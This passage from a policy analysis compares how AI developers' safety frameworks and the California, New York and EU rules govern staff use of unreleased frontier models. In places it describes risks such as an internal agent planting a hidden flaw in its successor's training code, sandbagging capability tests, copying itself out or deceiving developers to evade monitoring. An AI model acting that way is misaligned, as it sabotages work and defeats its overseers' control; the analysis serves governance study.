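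Suppose an in-house agent plants a permanent flaw in the training software for the next model. An assessor might rate this hazard as very unlikely (1), permanent (2), gradual in onset (0.5), hidden (2) and random (2), for a score of 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) = 10. With an instantaneous onset, it would score 16. A slow onset helps if it gives people time to react, but the formula lowers the score even for a hidden flaw, which gives them no such time. The assessor might not consider the flaw at all, because NVIDIA's list of frontier hazards consists of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination.

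Other parts of the document would help if NVIDIA applied them internally. It lists ways to restrict an agent, such as preventing it from setting itself new goals, carrying out long tasks or browsing the web, but engineering teams choose the controls they consider relevant. NVIDIA also gives separate risk teams the authority to intervene in development schedules, and it interviews engineers about early warning signs. Engineers who used a new model every day would be well placed to report odd behaviour. But the interviews supplement formal evaluations, and staff do not have to wait for them before using a model.

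NVIDIA's framework partly governs internal use. Its limit on access applies before deployment, but it covers who holds the weights rather than how staff use the model. A small change of wording could cover staff use too, such as a promise to complete the detailed risk assessment before staff use a frontier model for regular work.

### The five developers compared

The table includes both editions of Naver's framework because their grades differ. It omits Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, because METR's December 2025 index listed it among the signatories without a framework.

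| Developer and edition | What triggers an assessment | Treatment of internal use | Grade | Does any rule apply before use begins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, February 2025 | Development stages, with a final check near launch | Tighter limits on staff access to unreleased weights | Partly governed | Yes, on access to weights only |
| G42, February 2025 (from its summary and METR's quotations) | Evaluations throughout the lifecycle | Access controls that rise with the model's risk | Partly governed | Yes, on access only |
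| Magic (from METR's December 2025 comparison) | Deployment of a frontier coding model, by which time tests must exist | Planned tests for automated research and self-replication | Partly governed | None in the passages METR quotes |
| Naver, June 2024 | Three months, or a sixfold rise in performance | Loss-of-control evaluation, whether or not Naver launches the system | Partly governed | Not reliably; the evaluation could come up to three months later |
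| Naver, July 2026 | Planning and launch of an AI service | None, unless services that Naver "uses" include staff tools | Absent | No, unless staff tools count as services |
| NVIDIA, August 2025 | Design of a product, then significant changes to it | Frontier weights for "essential personnel" only; limits on fine-tuning | Partly governed | Yes, on access to weights and some fine-tuning |

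## What California and European rules require on internal use

Companies could once legally leave internal use out of their safety frameworks. Since January 2026, however, California has required the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York will require the same from January 2027. The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal use, but the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, covers it explicitly.

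### Which developers California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, places duties on internal use on companies it calls "large frontier developers". According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are developers that have trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model" and whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

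The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. If a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on the original training run and 0.3 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning (further training by reward), the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is over the limit. The model's abilities don't affect whether it counts as a frontier model under California law. NVIDIA's definition of "frontier" is narrower, so the company could have a frontier model under California law and none under its framework.

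A developer that passes the compute test but not the revenue test must report serious incidents and publish basic information when it releases a model, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

### Internal use in the text of SB 53

Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. A company's own engineers are not a third party, so their use isn't deployment, no matter how many of them use the model, whereas Meta's 2026 framework takes the opposite approach to internal use.

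SB 53 appears to cover internal use as well as deployment. It defines catastrophic risk as arising from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. All four are things the developer does, and deployment already covers giving the model to customers, so "use" most naturally means the developer's own use.

The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and large enough to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

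- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An internal coding agent that escaped its developer's control and shut down hospitals would clearly qualify as a catastrophic risk under the statute. A flaw that the agent planted in its successor would qualify only if it could foreseeably lead to a catastrophe of that size. Faster AI research is not a listed event, so a developer could use a model to build the next one in half the time without creating a catastrophic risk in the statutory sense, unless a listed event was a foreseeable result.

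A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Two expressly concern internal use. One is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The other is how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

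The second duty has no minimum scale, so it applies even to a model that only 30 researchers use. The first applies only to "extensive" internal use, a term the statute doesn't define, but it gives more guidance on timing, because a review that is part of the decision to use a model has to happen before the use, or at least before the use becomes extensive. xAI's December 2025 promise of a review "before extensive rollout" used very similar terms.

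SB 53 requires a public report on a model's risks only when the developer deploys it, which can be weeks after staff start using it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. During those six weeks, the public safeguard in California was whatever Anthropic had written in its framework about internal use. Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review before making the model available internally, including checks for whether it was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities. A day is short for such a review, but the example shows that a company can examine a model before its staff start relying on it.

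The statute does not specify how thorough the review must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, explains that developers must describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks but need not meet a particular standard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads the law a little more strictly, as requiring the framework to assess the risk from internal use. On either reading, the framework must address internal use, though a vague sentence might be enough.

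### What the state learns and what it can punish

Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule and notify the office in writing. The statute sets no minimum number of assessments, so how informative the summaries are depends on the company's own assessment programme.

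The public doesn't see the assessments that developers send to the state. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish them, but its sponsors dropped this and several other provisions to address opposition. The committee still considered the reports to the state particularly important, because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment and the public reports cover only released models.

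A quarterly summary can also arrive late. If a developer sends one on 1 April and gives its engineers a much more capable model on 2 April, the state may not learn of that model until July. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier system internally, and a full update within 14 days if the previous safety argument no longer holds. They present both as good practice beyond the legal minimum.

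Frontier developers must report certain incidents to California within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report the deception even if nobody was hurt, and must state on the reporting form whether the incident involved internal use. This duty also applies to developers below the revenue limit, so it covers some companies that are not legally required to publish a framework.

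Employees who assess or manage these risks can report violations to the state's attorney general, and SB 53 prohibits retaliation against them. This matters more for internal use than for public products, because customers can notice a chatbot's dangerous answers, but only an insider is likely to know that engineers started using a model before the promised review.

SB 53 does not require an independent check. The committee notes that amendments removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI nonetheless gave METR access to their most capable internal models for an assessment described in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). xAI, Microsoft and Amazon were not among the four.

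A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it

- fails to publish or send a compliant document,
- fails to report an incident,
- breaks its own framework, or
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the rule could reach. For Microsoft or Amazon the fine would be negligible, although a public lawsuit could hurt them more by damaging their reputations.

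SB 53 gives developers a reason to mention internal use in their frameworks, but because it penalizes them for breaking those frameworks, it also gives them a reason to be vague. Meta has promised to withhold a cyber-capable model from a deployment until it finishes the harder tests. If Meta let its engineers use such a model early, the attorney general could compare the date they began using it with the date the tests finished. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise only to "consider risks before extensive internal use."

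### How New York's law differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and the governor signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, the same definitions of deployment and catastrophic risk, and almost identical wording on internal use.

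New York's version is mostly stricter. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects. It needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. It has 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The office can also make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could eventually ask for more than a vague sentence. But the New York text has no whistleblower section.

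The law applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. The word "operate" seems to include a model that runs in the state but never reaches a customer.

### When internal use falls outside the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models mostly depend on placing a model on the market, which roughly means supplying it to others in the EU for the first time. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, explains that the rules don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

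A model that summarises a company's meetings would probably meet those conditions. A coding agent is harder to classify. xAI could argue that the small speed gain Grok 4.6 brought to Grok Chat wasn't essential to that service. It would be harder to argue this about an agent that does much of the work of training the next commercial model.

The exception may not help frontier developers much. The Act has additional rules for the most capable models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". By default, this category starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Recital 97, which explains the exception, appears to keep these models subject to their obligations even when they are used internally.

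Delaney and colleagues find, however, that the Act does not state explicitly whether the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers internal use. A company that never supplies a model to anyone in the EU could also argue that it isn't a "provider" of that model.

### What signatories to the EU Code must assess

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much clearer about internal use. Its glossary, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, defines use to include "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors". Signatories promise to write a framework that takes into account the models they use as well as those they sell, and to proceed with using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable.

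Some of those risks are specific to AI laboratories. Signatories must consider a model's ability to automate AI research, which California's definition of catastrophic risk omits. They must also protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work.

The chapter is less strict about timing. Signatories run quick evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose. They could make the first access by staff a trigger, but they don't have to. The full risk assessment is due before they place the model on the market. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes the full process as one for major deployment decisions, such as a release in the EU.

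Suppose a signatory finishes a model in March, lets its engineers use it at once, and launches it in May. It must judge the risks acceptable in March, but it can base that judgement on quick tests and leave the full assessment until May. If the full assessment goes badly, the chapter's specific instructions are to restrict or cancel the sale, add safeguards and assess the model again. The chapter has no equally specific instruction to take the model away from the engineers, although the general rule on "use" should require this.

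Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if they provide an interim report. They must explain how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If xAI placed Grok 4.5 on the EU market, it would therefore have to describe that model's part in training Grok 4.6. A model that stays inside the company needs no report of its own, but it might appear in the report on a commercial model, because signatories must outline how they will use other AI models to develop the commercial model further over the next six months.

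The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must address internal use | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models with a link to New York | Signatories with a systemic-risk model |
| Check before staff use | A described review before "extensive" use | The same, described "in detail" | Acceptable risk before any use; full assessment only before market |
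| Report to the authorities | Confidential summary, by default every three months | The same, on a schedule the office accepts | Model Report when the model reaches the market |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None in the Code itself |

Neither following nor breaking the Code conclusively shows whether a developer has complied with the AI Act. The AI Office enforces the Act itself, from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

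### Which developers have to address internal use

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They included Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral, as well as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, NVIDIA, G42, Naver and Magic were not on the list. Meta therefore has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

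It is harder to tell which companies California's law covers, because outsiders often don't know how much computing power a company used to train a model. Under the statute, the state's Department of Technology is to consider this problem when it recommends changes to the definitions.

| Developer | Duty to address internal use under SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA | Yes, if any of their models passes 10²⁶ operations; revenue is far above the limit | Microsoft and Amazon signed |
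| xAI | Apparently, since it declared in December 2025 that its framework complied | Signed the Safety and Security chapter |
| Naver, G42 | Only if they pass the compute test; G42's revenue would also have to qualify | Not listed |
| Cohere, Magic | Perhaps not, as both may be below the revenue limit | Cohere signed |

California law now requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe the company's approach to "all" ten subjects. A framework that does not mention internal use does not meet this requirement, because it omits one subject entirely and part of another. The same will be true in New York from January 2027.

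Microsoft and Amazon are most at risk of falling short of SB 53. Microsoft's 2026 edition has no express rule on internal use, although it appeared after the statute took effect, and Amazon's only edition is older than the statute. If either company has a model above the compute threshold, it would need to point to another published document or argue that its general wording is enough. Claiming that it had redacted the passage would not be enough, because SB 53 normally requires a developer to describe and justify any redaction in the published version.

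xAI has a better defence if "the use of the model" in its June 2026 edition includes its own use, as the phrase does in the EU Code. SB 53 also required it to publish a justification within 30 days if removing the December sentence was a material change.

In Europe, a gap in the public framework proves less. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted framework, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Microsoft and Amazon might therefore have told the AI Office about internal use without telling the public. For a company that hasn't signed, silence is a defect only if the AI Act itself covers internal use, which remains uncertain.

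## Whether silence means exemption or implied coverage

California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. If the framework doesn't mention internal use, it is unclear whether the developer breaks it when its engineers use a dangerous model every day. Under the exemption reading, the developer may use its models internally as it likes. Under the implied-coverage reading, general words such as "development" and "lifecycle" already restrict internal use. Under a third reading, the framework neither permits nor restricts internal use, and the company decides for itself.

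### The argument for exemption

The exemption reading has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A framework's duties start when the developer deploys or releases a model.
2. "Deploy" and "release" ordinarily mean giving outsiders access.
3. Developers mention their staff in security clauses, so they could have mentioned them in the rules on deployment as well.
4. Therefore, a framework that doesn't mention internal use leaves the developer free to use its models internally.

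The heaviest duties usually start with deployment. Microsoft's executives approve deployments, and Amazon's leadership makes its go/no-go decision before deployment. But some duties start earlier. Amazon promises extra security as soon as it determines that a model has crossed a threshold. In its 2026 framework, Meta writes that once a model reaches an operational threshold, mitigations "would be required throughout the model lifecycle". In June 2026, xAI said it may temporarily shut down a system if letting it "continue running" would unjustifiably increase a risk. xAI has no duty to use this power, but it could use it on a system that has no customers.

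The ordinary meaning of "deploy" is less clear than the argument assumes. People in the industry often use "deployment" for staff use too, although "release" suggests outsiders and SB 53 defines deployment as access for third parties. In the questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's regular assessment of AI companies, "broad deployment" means that many teams within the company have access for normal use. Meta's framework and xAI's draft already mentioned internal deployment in February 2025, the month Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks that left "deployment" undefined.

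Some companies also write "publicly deployed", as Amazon does in its central promise and xAI did in December 2025 when it described which models it trains to refuse criminal requests. The word "publicly" would be unnecessary if all deployment were public. These companies may have meant public deployment throughout, but on balance the wording favours the wider meaning of "deployment", which includes internal use.

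The premise about security clauses relies on the legal principle *expressio unius*, that naming one thing excludes others. If a museum's sign says that children and students enter free, a pensioner should expect to pay, because whoever wrote the sign presumably considered which groups to admit free. Cohere limits employees' access to unreleased weights, and Microsoft promises protection against insider threats. Both companies evidently thought about their staff, but neither limited what staff may do with a model.

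This inference works only if AI companies considered the alternatives when they wrote their frameworks, and there is little sign that they did so systematically. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve developers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Nobody would conclude that those developers had reserved a right to ignore such risks. They probably hadn't thought about the matter, hadn't got round to it, or didn't want to commit themselves.

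Silence on internal use is more likely to be deliberate in recent editions. The example framework in METR (2025) has a separate heading for internal-use risk reports, and SB 53 has required large developers to address the subject since January 2026. A company that revised its framework after that, as Microsoft did in February 2026, had less excuse for overlooking it. Deleting a sentence on internal use is better evidence of intent than never having written one, because the editor must have seen it. xAI deleted its sentence in June 2026, but the same edition contains the broader condition on "the use of the model", so xAI may have meant to replace a narrow promise with a wider one.

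Even if the premises were all true, the conclusion would be too strong. They would show that the framework doesn't restrict internal use, but not that it gives the company a permission it could cite in its defence.

### The argument for implied coverage

The opposing argument starts from the general words that frameworks do contain:

1. Frameworks govern a model's development or its whole lifecycle.
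2. Internal use is part of development, or at least of the lifecycle.
3. In Seoul, the companies promised to assess risks across the lifecycle.
4. A promise to halt development would be pointless if staff could carry on using the model.
5. Therefore, a framework restricts internal use even if it doesn't mention it.

The frameworks have a broad scope. In August 2025, xAI wrote that its framework covered risks from "development, deployment, and release", and it has kept those words in both later editions. Meta's 2026 edition covers "development, deployment, and use". In June 2026, xAI also wrote that it applies its risk process throughout the "entire model lifecycle", including training and the time before and after deployment. Staff can only use a model before or after its deployment, so this lifecycle includes internal use.

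But a statement of scope doesn't specify what a company must do. xAI applies its process "as appropriate", so it could accept that the process covers an internal model and still decide that the model needs no assessment this month. xAI would be in breach only if it had failed to perform a specific duty.

"Development" is a weaker basis for implied coverage than "lifecycle", because a company may define it as training and testing only, roughly as Meta did in 2025. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar distinction in its questionnaire, which uses "development access" for teams that are testing a model or developing it further. Under such a definition, an engineer who uses a finished model to build its successor is developing only the successor, and an assessment of the successor won't necessarily cover the older model's effects on it.

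This narrow definition also creates a problem for the exemption reading. If development ends when testing ends and deployment begins when customers get access, a model that thousands of employees use every day is in neither stage. A company could write its framework that way, but the gap would be strange in a document about preventing catastrophes. It is more natural to count regular use by staff as "deployment" when a company defines "development" so narrowly.

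The argument from Seoul is less persuasive. If a company promised to assess risks across the lifecycle and then published a framework that covers less, the obvious conclusion is that it hasn't fully kept its promise, not that the framework implicitly covers the rest. The Seoul text may help readers choose between two possible meanings of a word in a framework, such as Microsoft's "deployment", but it can't supply a missing rule. Even for interpreting a word, it is not very specific evidence, because it doesn't mention developers' own use of their models.

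The argument from halting clauses is better. If a company stops training a dangerous model but lets its engineers use the latest saved version to write code for the next one, that use may speed up the next model's development. This would defeat much of the purpose of halting, though the dangerous model would at least not become more capable.

The argument also works only for companies that promise to halt development, and the weaker the promise, the less one can infer from it about internal use. METR found no such promise in Amazon's or xAI's framework, and elsewhere these promises have become weaker. The Future of Life Institute traces the change at Google DeepMind, where version 1.0 of the framework said that the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, version 2.0 said only that its response "may involve" this, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such commitment.

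### Why legal rules of interpretation fit imperfectly

The argument from halting clauses is an example of reading by purpose. When a rule allows two meanings, courts often prefer the one that serves the rule's purpose. If a park bans vehicles to protect visitors, the ban presumably doesn't apply to an ambulance coming to help one of them.

Frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes, and a model can escape control before it has any customers, so reading a framework by its purpose supports covering internal use where loss of control is the concern. It gives less support for covering internal use where the concern is weapons, because the main worry there is an outsider who wants to do harm. Companies also have other purposes. Microsoft writes that it crafted its framework "with an eye toward flexibility and durability". An executive could argue that Microsoft left out internal use to keep research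 flexible, and nothing in the framework would refute this.

Courts also sometimes read unclear wording against the party that wrote it. If an insurance policy is ambiguous about burst pipes, courts often side with the customer, because the insurer chose the words and the customer could only accept or refuse them. Under this principle, "deployment" in a safety framework would include use by the company's own staff unless the company had excluded it.

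However, the principle protects someone who has made an agreement, and a voluntary framework is not an agreement with anyone. The public has neither signed nor paid for it, and the company can normally change it without anyone's consent. Companies might also respond to a strict reading by publishing less.

SB 53 lets the state seek a penalty when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A court may be reluctant to punish a company for breaking an unclear rule, so doubt about whether a silent framework covers internal use could favour the developer.

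Interpreting ambiguity against the author makes more sense outside court. When a company publishes a framework to earn trust, readers have no reason to give it credit for a restriction it could have stated in one sentence. The omission is a reason to withhold praise, but it does not show that the company has broken a promise.

### The discretion view

On the discretion view, a company whose framework doesn't mention internal use has neither promised to restrict it nor announced that it won't. Somebody in the company still has to decide whether to restrict it, without guidance from the framework.

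The three views differ on whether an engineer may start using a new model. Under the exemption reading, she may. Under the implied-coverage reading, she must wait until the company has completed the checks its framework requires. Under the discretion view, the framework doesn't settle the question, so she has to ask whoever is in charge. If something then goes wrong, the company can't cite the framework in its defense and critics can't accuse it of violating the framework, though they can still argue that the decision was reckless.

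The way companies write their frameworks supports this view. The frameworks contain many discretionary phrases, and Stelling and colleagues found that they often don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. They suggest that frameworks currently work better "as tools for internal iteration on AI risk management" than for holding companies to account. If so, a gap in a framework may mean only that the company hasn't finished writing it.

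The discretion and exemption readings assign responsibility differently, even though they may often lead to the same result in practice, because a company that wants to build its next model quickly will use its discretion to let its engineers start. Under the exemption reading, the company has already justified the use by publishing a framework that allows it. Under the discretion reading, it still owes an explanation for each decision, and a regulator or board member can ask for one.

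A more serious danger is applying the discretion view too widely. Nearly every sentence in these documents is vague in some respect, and if vagueness always meant discretion, no company would have promised anything. Microsoft's rule that executives must approve a deployment is still a requirement, even though the scope of "deployment" is uncertain.

The best reading of silence therefore depends on what the framework contains. If it has no relevant rule, as in Naver's 2026 edition on the stricter reading of its wording, silence is most accurately described as leaving the developer discretion. If it has a rule and only the scope of one word is in doubt, it is better to work out what that word most plausibly means in that document. The exemption reading is the least convincing as a general theory because it treats an omission as permission, although it describes the practical effect of Amazon's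 rules fairly well.

### Five hundred engineers, three months and no release

The table applies each framework to a hypothetical model that its developer does not plan to release. The model finishes training in December, and the developer's tests put it above a threshold for cyberattacks. From January to the end of March, 500 engineers in many teams use it as a coding agent through an internal tool, without handling the weights. The table treats each framework as if it were in force throughout. Under the wider reading, the disputed word covers these engineers, and under the narrower reading it does not.

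| Framework | Requirement on the wider reading | Requirement on the narrower reading | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | No use until the risk is down to Moderate; until then, access for the core research team only | Access for the core research team only | Before January on both readings |
| Meta, 2026 | Validated mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate, and an executive's approval | Regular assessment of internal use | Wider: before January. Narrower: no fixed date |
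| xAI, December 2025 | A review of risks such as oversight evasion, with no required result | None, if 500 engineers are not an "extensive rollout" | Wider: before use becomes extensive |
| xAI, June 2026 | Acceptable risks as a condition of use | A full assessment once a year; an optional one if use within xAI's systems raises the risk | Wider: before January. Narrower: possibly after March |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Review, mitigation down to medium, and executives' approval | Weights for core teams only; a pause if Microsoft can't mitigate the risk | Wider: before January. Narrower: weight limits once the model is rated high; no date for a pause |
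| Amazon, 2025 | Mitigations and a go/no-go decision | Extra security for the model; staff access by permission group | Wider: before January. Narrower: security once Amazon finds that the model is over the threshold |

Meta's 2025 text gives the clearest result, because almost nobody would call 500 engineers across many teams a "core research team". Whether "release" includes internal deployment makes no difference for these engineers.

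The disputed wording in Meta's 2026 edition is a glossary sentence saying that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment. The wider reading is more natural, and under it Meta must act before January. A model is High for cyberattacks if, for example, it breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish in at least one of ten attempts without setting off the standard defences, or if it produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in widely used software. Meta would then test the model again with the protections available for the planned deployment, such as identity checks, strict rate limits, abuse monitoring and logs. All of these would work on an internal coding tool, so Meta could approve access for the 500 engineers quite quickly if it judged that the protections reduced the risk to moderate.

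Under the same edition, if a team gave the agent a new tool that made it better at hacking, but the change was not "material", Meta would presume that the model kept its High rating. The team would have to keep protections at least as strong as before. This is a useful rule for internal use, where engineers often add tools, although Meta doesn't define "material" in that passage.

xAI's December edition had no numerical threshold for cyberattacks. xAI relied on outside assessments which found its models less capable than a human professional, and it concluded that training them to refuse was enough for the time being. A model that outperformed professionals would have removed the basis for that conclusion, but the framework set no consequence for this. The sentence on internal use would still have required a review, provided that 500 engineers counted as extensive. Since xAI could have started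 with 20 engineers and added more each week, it is hard to say on which day the review would have been due.

Whether xAI's June edition covers internal use depends almost entirely on whether "the use of the model" includes xAI's own use. xAI's listed cyber measures, including refusal training, filters and monitoring of "production deployments", mainly concern attackers who misuse the product. They would offer little protection if xAI's engineers had a version without refusals, or if the model, acting as an agent, broke into systems nobody had asked it to touch.

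For Microsoft and Amazon, the lack of a release plan matters more than the number of engineers, because a rule tied to launch may then never apply. If a launch were planned, a bad result might at least lead the company to withdraw the model from its staff too. Microsoft also screens its models every six months, so the three months could fall between two screenings. The wider reading fits Microsoft's framework better and would require the engineers to wait for approval. The narrower reading fits Amazon's better and would require Amazon to protect the model from theft, but not to decide whether its engineers should be using it.

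### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

These readings are about what companies have promised, which may differ from what they do. The best available evidence on what they do comes from the Future of Life Institute, which asks developers whether outside experts test their models before or after broad internal deployment, what testing they require for that deployment, and which safeguards they use.

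Three companies answered the Future of Life Institute's questions in July 2025, five in November, and five in 2026. The table gives the answers to the first two questions.

| Round | Who answered | Outside tests and broad internal deployment | Testing required for internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | OpenAI: tests came after. One other: some came before | xAI: no formal requirements. Zhipu AI: formal, but less strict than for outsiders. OpenAI: extra safeguards at the Critical level |
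| November 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai (Zhipu AI's new name), Anthropic, Google DeepMind | OpenAI: after. One other: before. One other: some before | OpenAI: as in July. One other: no formal requirements. One other: the same effort as for outsiders |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Z.ai, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | OpenAI: after. One other: before | OpenAI: its own description of its monitoring. Z.ai: formal, but less strict than for outsiders |

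The 2026 index covers nine companies, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not respond to its survey. Of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, only Meta and xAI have answered any of the surveys, and never in the same round.

xAI's answer from July 2025 fits the exemption reading best. The company had no formal requirements for internal deployment, and the only safeguard it selected was keeping a record of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Such a record helps people to reconstruct what a model did but doesn't stop it. Yet xAI's framework was not silent at the time. The draft of February 2025 was still its latest text, and in it xAI had planned safeguards before broad internal deployment. An explicit plan on paper had not become a formal requirement in practice.

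Zhipu AI, by contrast, had formal requirements but no published framework. It said that it analysed all internal interactions for abnormal activity and monitored outputs in real time. In 2026, Z.ai added that it had successfully tested withdrawing a model within the past year, including from internal deployments. If these answers are accurate, a company can control internal use without making a public commitment. However, these are the company's own claims, and the institute found no public plan to support them.

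OpenAI gave the same answer about timing in all three rounds, although its framework does address internal deployment. The 2026 index concludes that the period of internal use remains "largely unassessed" and recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks before broad internal use. That conclusion is a little broader than the question, which was about external tests, and OpenAI may have run its own tests before its staff began using the model. OpenAI also told the institute that a monitoring system reviews all its standard internal coding agents, including their reasoning and the tools they use.

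The index describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal deployment, although its table records that another respondent answered "before". That answer gives no date, model or explanation, so it shows only that at least one company claims to run external tests before internal deployment, which is the safer order.

On the whole, the survey answers favour the discretion view. If companies took general words about development or the lifecycle to restrict internal use, those with frameworks should report formal checks and those without should report fewer. The answers don't fit this pattern neatly. But the sample is small, the companies chose whether to answer, and a company's behaviour shows how it understands its framework only if it is trying to follow it. xAI, for example, might have agreed in 2025 that its draft called for safeguards but not yet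 have put them in place.

In 2026, Meta told the institute that it had "substantially implemented" its framework. Of the four frameworks in the example, only Meta's defines internal deployment. But Meta did not answer the question about what testing it requires before broad internal deployment, which only OpenAI and Z.ai answered, so it is unclear whether Meta applies its general rules to its own engineers.

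The institute also asked whether companies have a written policy of telling an outside authority when a model exceeds their limit for unacceptable risk, "even if the model will not be released". OpenAI said it had none. Z.ai said its policy requires it to inform a regulator, and Google DeepMind said it aims to share relevant information with governments where this would help safety. The law may still require a report, but if a company kept such a model for its own engineers, the public would probably hear about it only after an incident or a leak.

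## Why open-weight and product-focused developers leave internal use out

The developers whose frameworks lack a clear rule on internal use tend to have different businesses from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. NVIDIA publishes the weights of its models, while Amazon and Naver build models mainly for their own services. These differences may explain the omission, but twelve companies are too few to show that they do, and the omission is hardly a pattern among open-weight developers.

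### How strong the pattern is

The table sorts the twelve developers by the grade of their latest framework and by how they mainly made their models available when they published that framework. Product-focused developers build models mainly for their own products, cloud services or business customers. The laboratories also sell products, but their main purpose is to build more capable general models.

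| Type | Governed by an operative rule | Partly governed | Named without a rule, or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | None | NVIDIA | None |
| Product-focused | Meta | Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 | Naver |
| Laboratory | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (for some risks) | Magic | xAI |

Three of the five laboratories have an operative rule, compared with one of the seven other developers. This difference could be due to chance. If four rules were distributed at random among the twelve companies, the laboratories would get at least three of them about 15% of the time. The classification is also debatable, because Google DeepMind belongs to a company with many products. If it counted as product-focused, two of the four remaining laboratories would have a rule, compared with two of the eight other developers, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time.

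The three laboratories with rules on internal use were also the first to publish frameworks, so they have had the most time to fill gaps. Their experience could explain the difference just as well as their business does.

The evidence that open-weight developers leave internal use out is even weaker. Meta was an open-weight developer in February 2025, and its framework already mentioned internal deployment. METR's December 2025 index lists no framework for Mistral or Zhipu AI, which are both known for open weights. That leaves only NVIDIA, and one company isn't enough to establish a pattern.

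### Six possible reasons

None of these developers appears to have explained publicly why it left internal use out. Some have published views that could explain the omission, but it is an inference that those views caused it.

| Possible reason | Developers it fits best | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The feared harm is misuse by outsiders | Amazon, G42, Meta in 2025 | Company statements about risk |
| Nobody can recall published weights, so keeping a model inside looks safe | NVIDIA, Meta in 2025 | Company statements on open release; inference on internal use |
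| The company already had a launch review | Amazon, Cohere, Naver | Company statements that the reviews exist |
| The developer thinks its models are too weak | NVIDIA, Meta in 2025 | Company statements about its models |
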